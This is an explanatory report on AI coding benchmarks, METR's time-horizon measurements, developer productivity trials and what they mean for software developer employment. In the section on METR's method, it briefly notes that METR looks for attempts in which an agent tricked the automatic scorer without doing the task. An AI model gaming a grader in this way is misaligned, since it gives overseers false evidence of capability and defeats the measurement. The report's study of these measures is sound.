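# AI coding ability and developer employment: why gains on coding benchmarks have not shown up clearly in jobs

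## Why would better AI coding be expected to change developer employment?

Since the early 2020s, technology companies have sold AI systems that write, test and correct code, and economists who study AI and jobs have paid particular attention to software developers, who used to do all of this work by hand. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, reason that if generative AI is going to change the job market substantially, the change should appear among programmers first. They point to usage data from February 2025, when computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the queries to Anthropic's chatbot Claude but only 3.4 percent of the US workforce. Programming made up a much smaller share of ChatGPT prompts, 4.2 percent.

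AI systems can now do long stretches of programming work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the leading models' horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Employment has not changed to match. Crane and Soto found that the number of "coders", workers in programming-intensive occupations, still grew by about 1 percent a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Not everyone accepts that this is a puzzle, because some economists, including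 Crane and Soto, do see an effect. Growth had been far faster before ChatGPT, and they attribute a good part of the slowdown to something that affected coders but not their colleagues in the same industries.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reviewed the research in *What is really happening to jobs?* and judged AI's effect on total employment to be small so far. It also gave weight to work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found a marked decline in employment among young software developers, while employment among older ones held steady or grew. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. These findings are compatible, because an occupation can grow more slowly than it would have without AI, and take in fewer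 beginners, while still growing.

### Tasks and jobs

Most of what AI coding systems do well is routine software work, meaning well-specified programming whose result someone can check, such as fixing a described bug, writing tests, or adding a standard feature. The check matters as much as the specification because developers of AI models train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and is much easier where a computer can confirm success automatically. By contrast, Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a job that calls for judgment about what is worth measuring, its staff found none of the results useful.

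A software developer's job includes many tasks besides routine software work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists developers' duties in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Developers analyze what users need, plan how the parts of a system will fit together, recommend upgrades to customers, and maintain and test programs after release. They also document the system for whoever works on it next, settle requirements such as security, and explain the software to nontechnical customers. The Bureau states that "writing code is not their primary responsibility".

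The economists Crane and Soto think this understates how much developers code. O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, scores the importance of computer programming in most occupations from 1 to 5, but has no score for software developers. Crane and Soto estimated one from O*NET's list of developer tasks and got 2.28, which is lower than the score for business intelligence analysts. They thought this was too low, so they looked at how workers had described their jobs in a 2018 census survey. Many developers had used phrases like "write code", and Crane and Soto manually set the score at 4. Their reading is plausible, but the job descriptions leave room for doubt. Crane and Soto could label only about a third of developers' descriptions as clearly programming, compared with nearly all of programmers' descriptions, because many developers had written something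 like "develop software", which could also include design.

The disagreement matters for jobs because the time an AI tool saves depends on how much of the week a developer spends writing code. If the tool halves coding time, a developer who spends a third of the week coding saves a sixth of the week, while one who codes nearly all day saves almost half.

### From a capable system to a changed headcount

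For better AI coding to alter the number of developers, and for anyone to notice, several things have to happen:

1. AI can do a programming task.
2. Firms adopt the AI system.
3. Developers work faster with it.
4. Firms produce more software.
5. Firms need fewer developers, or more.
6. Surveys and other records register the change.

Any step between better AI coding and changes in employment can fail. Adoption, for example, is much less complete than one might expect from the abilities of the newest models. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20 percent of US firms use AI, and a household survey in which over 40 percent of employed people use it at work. The numbers differ partly because large firms adopt sooner and employ more people. Most adopters confine AI to one or two business functions or use it infrequently.

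In theory, faster coding could either reduce or increase developer employment. Suppose a company's ten developers build a hundred features a year, and AI doubles their speed. If customers still want only a hundred features, the company needs five developers. But faster work also makes each feature cheaper to build, and if the company or a competitor lowers its prices, customers may order more. At two hundred features, the company still needs all ten developers, and at three hundred it has to hire five more. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. It also depends on how far prices fall, since developers' pay is only part of the cost of software and a firm with little competition may keep the savings as profit.

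Crane and Soto expect buyers to respond more strongly in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to think of new products and build them. Job losses or slow growth could therefore come before expansion. Crane and Soto add that AI may create new kinds of coding-intensive products, and that people in other occupations may start writing their own software with AI, which would increase the amount of software without involving developers. In the Census Bureau figures that SIEPR cites, only 5 percent of firms have so far seen any effect of AI on employment, and as many of those report gains as losses.

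Employment can also change before AI makes developers faster. Hiring and dismissing people is expensive, so a firm that expects AI to replace some of its developers next year has reason to stop recruiting now. Crane and Soto raise this possibility about their own result. A slowdown in coder employment would then reflect what managers expect from AI, and would not show that AI had already raised productivity.

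### Headcount, hiring, separations and postings

Headcount, the number of people employed at a given time, rises with hiring and falls with separations. Separations include resignations, retirements, dismissals and, when the count is for an occupation, moves into another line of work. Headcount can change little even when many people are hired and many leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of developers, quality assurance analysts and testers will rise by 185,400 between 2025 and 2035, or about 18,500 a year. It also projects 106,100 openings a year, more than four in five of which would come from people leaving the occupation. If employers did not replace any of the people who left, the group would shrink by between 4 and 5 percent a year without any dismissals.

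An effect of AI could show up in hiring well before it shows up in headcount, because employers who need fewer developers can wait for some to leave and not replace them. That leaves fewer openings for people trying to get hired.

Job postings are a less direct measure of employment. They are advertised vacancies, a sign of how much labor employers want, and one advertisement may stand for several jobs or for none that the employer ever fills. (The Bureau's "openings" are a projection of growth plus replacement.) Postings swing much more widely than headcount does. Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed in which postings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, while the number of coders did not fall nearly as much proportionally.

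The number of developers can rise even if AI is eliminating jobs. AI's effect is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without AI. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so each study has to estimate it, and much of the disagreement among economists is about how to do so.

### Where the numbers come from

Researchers draw on six main kinds of data.

- The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of US households. Interviewers ask people for their job title and usual duties, and analysts assign an occupation from the answers.
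- The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey goes to employers, who report how many workers they have in each occupation.
- The Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey also goes to employers, every month and on a large scale, but it counts jobs by industry and not by occupation.
- Payroll records, such as those of the payroll company ADP, let researchers follow employment by age and occupation, though only at firms that use the service.
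- Online career profiles and résumés show when people joined and left particular employers, as far as people keep them up to date.
- Job advertisements, from sites such as Indeed, measure postings.

The Current Population Survey (CPS), which samples households, has weaknesses that matter for studying AI's effect on jobs. It is comparatively small and noisy, and it has diverged from the employer survey, the Current Employment Statistics (CES). Between March 2023 and March 2024, total employment grew by 0.3 percent in the CPS and by 1.2 percent in the CES. Used directly, the CPS therefore shows a slowdown after the pandemic in many occupations that did not slow down. To correct for this, Crane and Soto multiply each occupation's share of employment in the CPS by total employment in the CES. They also had to fill in October 2025, for which no CPS data exist.

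The OEWS has a larger sample, about 1.1 million establishments, but its estimates are slow to show changes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of responses collected over three years, starting in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The Bureau updates each establishment's total employment, but the mix of occupations is still based partly on the older responses. If firms began to employ fewer developers relative to other staff in 2024, the published figures would show the change only gradually. The survey also excludes the self-employed, so it misses freelance developers.

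### Programmers, developers and coders

"Programmer" and "software developer" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but in employment statistics they are occupations of very different size. In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes programmers as people who turn software developers' designs into working code, and counts 121,200 of them in 2024. It notes that the two jobs overlap at some businesses. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* lists "Java Developer" among the occupation's job titles, so someone with the title "developer" may well be counted as a programmer.

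Even for one occupation, sources disagree on total employment. Data USA's *Computer programmers*, a page on a website that republishes public statistics, lists 297,506 programmers in 2024, well over twice the Bureau's number. Differences in classification are a more likely explanation than self-employment, because the Bureau's count already includes self-employed programmers, who make up only 6 percent of it. Applying Crane and Soto's shares from the household survey to the 158 million nonfarm jobs of late 2022 gives an even higher estimate of about 455,000.

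Coders are a much wider group. Crane and Soto include every occupation with an O*NET programming score above 2.76. Software developers make up about 37 percent of the group, the largest share. The rest includes programmers, computer scientists, web developers, and database and network administrators, but also statistical assistants, physicists and operators of computer-controlled machine tools. The cutoff was meant to exclude information systems managers, who score 2.75.

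| Group | Number of jobs | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 121,200 | 2024 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Computer programmers | 297,506 | 2024 | Data USA |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Software developers | about 2.2 million | 2022 | calculated from household survey shares in Crane and Soto |
| Coders | about 5.7 million | 2022 | Crane and Soto |

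The apparent effect of AI on "programming jobs" can be positive or negative depending on which occupation is counted. The Bureau projects a 6 percent fall in programmers from 2024 to 2034 and a 10 percent rise in developers from 2025 to 2035. It expects AI to automate repetitive programming and developers to take over some of the more skilled programming, so part of the programmers' decline would be work moving from one category to the other.

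The wider category avoids that problem because moves between programmer and developer stay inside it, but deciding which jobs to include is partly a matter of judgment. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all their estimates still pointed to slower growth after ChatGPT, but about half lost statistical significance. Leaving out software developers made little difference, which suggests that the slowdown in coder employment growth was not limited to them.

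## What do coding benchmarks measure, and do the scores carry over to real projects?

Most of the evidence that AI has become good at programming comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a coding agent can fix real bugs. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little human input. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Both measures rose steeply during 2025, and the time horizon kept rising in 2026. The effect on employment depends on whether agents with high scores can also do the work that firms pay developers for.

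### SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Someone who finds a bug in a project describes it in an "issue". A developer with a fix submits the changed code as a "pull request", and one of the project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, decides whether to merge it into the main version. Larger projects also have automated tests, which run parts of the program and check the results.

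According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the benchmark's designers collected pull requests that maintainers had merged, along with the matching issues, and kept only those that also changed the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these bug fixes, from twelve popular projects in the programming language Python. Each one becomes a task:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the fix.
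2. It searches the code, edits files and runs the program.
3. It submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, without having seen the tests that came with the human fix.
4. A grading program applies the patch and runs those hidden tests, along with older tests that the project already passed.

The agent solves a task only if its code passes all the hidden tests and the older tests. For example, if an issue reports that a calendar program crashes on February 29, the hidden tests would open the calendar on that date and check what appears, and the older tests would check that other dates still work. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

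Scores rose by about 13 percentage points between April and November 2025. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley put the best score at about 64 percent in April and 75 percent in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. His figures are informal, but they fit a table of test results in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), where three of the four models scored 76.2, 76.3 and 77.2 percent in November.

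By then the best models' SWE-bench scores were too close to rank them reliably. A difference of one percentage point is five tasks out of 500, which chance could easily produce. The three models' scores differed more on other tests in the same table. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, they scored 54.2, 47.6 and 42.8 percent. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming and rates models the way chess players are rated, they ranged from 1,418 to 2,439 points. The model with the highest SWE-bench score came last of the three on both tests.

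SWE-bench also has faults that can raise or lower scores. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the human fix during training, and Epoch AI considers this a reason to doubt that scores carry over to companies' private code. Some tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI found that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the issue.

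Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid some of these problems. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025, keeps the same format but uses larger changes from 41 projects, some of them private. It still uses tests to judge patches, so it doesn't measure whether a maintainer would accept them.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR (2026) had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written contributions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

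Maintainers can be inconsistent and sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written patches and adjusted the results for how often they rejected those. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the share of AI-written patches that maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers rejected these patches for poor code quality, for breaking unrelated code, and in some cases for failing to fix the bug. If about half of passing patches are unacceptable, an agent that scores 60 percent produces a usable fix for around 30 percent of issues.

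METR cautions against treating this as a limit on what AI can do. Human developers normally revise a pull request after a poor review, but the agents had no chance to. A firm could close some of the gap by having a developer comment on the patch and the agent revise it, though this would take some of the developer's time. Maintainers' ratings of the patches may also have improved more slowly than test scores as the models advanced, though METR's evidence for that is weaker. The study covers no models from 2026, so the share of acceptable patches could well be higher now.

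### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

A score on SWE-bench cannot go above 100 percent, and it doesn't show how large the solved tasks are. METR designed the time horizon to express ability in a familiar unit, the time the work would take a person. The method needs human completion times, AI results on the same tasks, and a curve that relates the two.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of METR's task suite introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent might have to write a function or train a program to sort items into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer.

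METR measures how long the tasks take by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one, two and four hours is two hours. When no suitable human times exist, an expert estimates the length instead. This was the case for 29 percent of tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

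METR next has each AI system attempt each task several times, typically eight, and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It also looks for attempts in which the agent tricked the scorer without doing the task. Finally, it fits a curve for the probability of success. In METR's formula, written here in a simpler but equivalent form, the probability p that a system completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

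where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50 percent time horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so doubling a task's length always lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

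The same formula gives a system's 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). A system with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a 20 percent chance of completing an 8-hour task. If β were 0.5, the system would fail short tasks more often and its 80 percent horizon would be only 7.5 minutes, but its 50 percent horizon would still be 2 hours.

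For GPT-5, METR originally measured time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which makes β about 0.8. An employer who wants work to be right nearly every time would care about much higher success rates. Taken literally, the formula gives GPT-5 a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish horizons at that level because doing so would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

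METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. A developer who knew which tasks belonged in which group could delegate the first group without much risk.

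### From a few minutes to 12 hours

METR's time-horizon estimates for leading models rose from a few minutes in 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra of METR gives those for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
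| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

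By May 2026 the suite had almost no tasks left that challenged the best models, and METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America, METR released an update in November with tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons depends somewhat on the period and the tasks. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025. With the 2026 suite, the doubling time was about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The increase from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. That calculation is rough because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom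 of that range is about five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model, because METR had few long tasks on which to test the strongest models. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but she points out that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks of over eight hours at least some of the time. It solved four of them reliably.

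Even measured human times are imprecise. METR calculates that about 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. One correction lowered the leading 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

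Other corrections raise the time horizons. METR discards failed human attempts, even though a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of that analysis.

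The choice of curve also affects the estimated time horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the original curve could fit those failures only by sloping gently, which also raised the predicted success on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

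A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's result. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, although most models' results changed by less than 10 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published solutions, and METR thinks it more likely that the model was especially good at a few machine learning problems in the public set.

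Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether equal movements on METR's chart represent equal progress. The chart's scale is logarithmic, so the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, estimating each task's difficulty for AI from which systems had solved it. METR's formula assumes that this difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Their version, which allows the line to bend, was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it.

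For tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length, so a system that could do 3-minute tasks needed only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones. Outside that range the relationship was close to METR's straight line, so the objection applies mostly to models from before 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of an hour, and later growth took place in the range where human time predicts difficulty fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the suite's tasks only go up to 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line.

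Other measures of AI ability have this problem too. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no such measure has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so any claim that AI is improving exponentially depends on what someone chose to plot. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of programming problems that involve mathematics, and treats the resulting time horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of people and problems. A 12-hour horizon is therefore best read as a result on the kind of task METR uses.

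### Real tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to report how well their agents do on work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks from the company's researchers. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where it could not tell. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Agents in METR's tests get no such help, so a success in OpenAI's data can mean less than a success on METR's suite.

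The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's November follow-up, agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50 percent horizon on this work at around two or three hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, such as Opus 4.6, should complete roughly 70 to 75 percent of three-hour tasks, if its success falls off with length about as it did for earlier models. The comparison is imperfect, since Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model that OpenAI's researchers were probably not using. But OpenAI also found that its own models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

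The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous. He compares the companies' internal results with time horizons he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80 percent success, his horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, he derives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

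METR's measurements point to a smaller gap. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is a 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon for GPT-5, and about a tenth as long for Opus 4.6. If those fractions hold, a model with a 12-hour 50 percent horizon would have an 80 percent horizon between 72 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes, or about 6 to 12 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50 percent success the gap is narrower, perhaps fivefold, though it may have grown with the stronger models released since February. The ratios of 133 and 177 are higher partly because they compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google were using themselves.

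Even a fivefold gap would matter a lot to an employer, but some of it may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses the objection that some delegated tasks were impossible. If an employee asks an agent to find a bug that does not exist, or to make a program faster than the hardware allows, the agent will fail however capable it is. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Naam also answers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

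Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. This is only a few months of data, but if the slower growth continued, METR's doubling time would be a poor guide to how fast AI is taking over developers' work.

### Why well-specified tasks run ahead

Training explains much of the difference, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI found that, of several measures of AI ability, those on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. A test can show within seconds whether a bug is gone, but developers might not know whether they chose the better of two designs for a payment system until it has run for a year.

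METR measures the length of a task by timing people who, like the agent, have never seen the project before. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its times probably overstate how long the task would take someone who does similar work every day. A bug that takes a newcomer two hours to find might take the developer who wrote that part of the program ten minutes. An agent that finds the bug has done a two-hour task on METR's scale, but has saved that developer ten minutes at most.

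Benchmark instructions are also more complete than those in most jobs. Before programming, a developer often has to find out what a customer wants, which may have come up in a conversation months ago. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Models have made some progress on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR rated the evaluations designed by Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish because the results are difficult to score.

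METR has tried to correct common misreadings of its time horizon. An 8-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for eight hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. It also does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour piece of intellectual work, since the tasks are mostly technical and METR expects horizons for other work to differ enormously. Finally, it does not mean that AI can do a developer's job, because an experienced employee knows far more about the project than METR's testers do, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

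Agents also do much better on some tasks than their time horizon suggests. Cotra lists a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates code written in C into instructions a computer can run), and a conversion of a large game to run on a different system. Each would take one person weeks or months, and agents produced versions that were imperfect but better than most people had expected. These tasks are unusually easy to specify. A developer can check a new C compiler against existing ones and a converted game against the original.

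Cotra thinks agents may be able to take on very large projects by dividing them up. A one-hour debugging session is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a team can break a month's work into smaller pieces. If most large projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. She guesses that splitting a six-month project into pieces clear enough for workers without that understanding could itself be a two-month task.

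## How much faster do developers work with AI tools?

Coding benchmarks mostly test AI systems that work alone. At a company, a developer usually has to write instructions, wait, check the code and fix mistakes, which can use up the time that AI saves on writing code. Researchers have tried to measure the net effect with experiments, surveys and estimates from finished code, and their results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving.

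The speed-up from AI is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a task goes from two hours to one, the speed-up is 2. Some researchers would report this as 50 percent less time and others as 100 percent more output per hour. A speed-up below 1 means AI slowed the work.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early laboratory experiments found large gains on small tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two in which developers with AI assistance took 56 percent and 21 percent less time, which means they worked about 2.3 and 1.3 times as fast. In the experiment with the larger gain, developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. AI training data probably included many similar programs, and few developers do this kind of work every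 day.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company ran on their own staff. Each company gave a random group of developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. According to MIT Sloan, recent hires and junior developers increased their output by 27 to 39 percent, and senior developers by 8 to 13 percent.

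If the tasks stayed the same size and the hours stayed the same, developers who completed 26 percent more tasks would be working 1.26 times as fast. But nobody had fixed the list of tasks in advance, so developers could raise the count by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) includes only 14 studies of productivity, all published between 2022 and 2025, and half of them took place in laboratories. Studies are also hard to combine because they measure productivity in different ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five.

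### METR's trial of early 2025

For METR's trial, Becker and colleagues wanted to study real work with a measure that AI could not inflate. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

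Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including automatic code suggestions. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported the time they spent on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

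The analysis used the forecasts to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. Developers also defined each task before the coin toss, so AI could not raise the task count by changing what a task was.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and those done with AI took 19 percent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had forecast a reduction of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

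Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Several were particular to the setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large, and the AI tools often produced code that needed correcting. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models helping in this one.

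The trial's speed measurement is now mainly of historical interest, because the leading models' time horizon grew about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The gap between what developers believed and the measured times still matters, because much of the newer evidence consists of developers' own estimates.

### Why METR's second trial probably understates the gain

METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some of these projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

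| Developers | Tools | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning | late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new | late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speed-up. But METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because the coin toss would have barred them from using AI on half of their tasks. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

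Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so all ten take 15 hours instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.33. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no speed-up.

METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble saying how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

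METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup and that developers were likely to be faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It is unclear how much faster they were. Only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the data, which limits the error, but the missing developers included those who use AI most. METR has since planned different designs, such as shorter experiments with stricter rules.

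### Speed and value

Even with perfect measurements of time, it would be difficult to say how much faster developers work with AI, because people with AI choose different work. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour to write, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but not for a document. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they now write four documents and eight pull requests a day.

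There are two ways to calculate the speed-up. The original eight pieces of work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand and takes eight with AI, a speed-up of 1.5. The gain in value lies between these figures and depends on how well extra pull requests make up for not having extra documents. METR uses the formula

value = √(documents × pull requests)

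Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41 percent.

The gap widens as AI becomes more capable. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the engineer does the old work 1.67 times as fast and the new work 3 times as fast, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. The engineer now writes four pull requests a day, which would have taken 20 hours by hand, but the engineer would never have spent that long on them because they were not worth it.

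In an extreme case, which METR calls a "Cadillac task", somebody does a task only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to program by hand. This counts as saving days, even if the dashboard is hardly worth an hour of the researcher's time.

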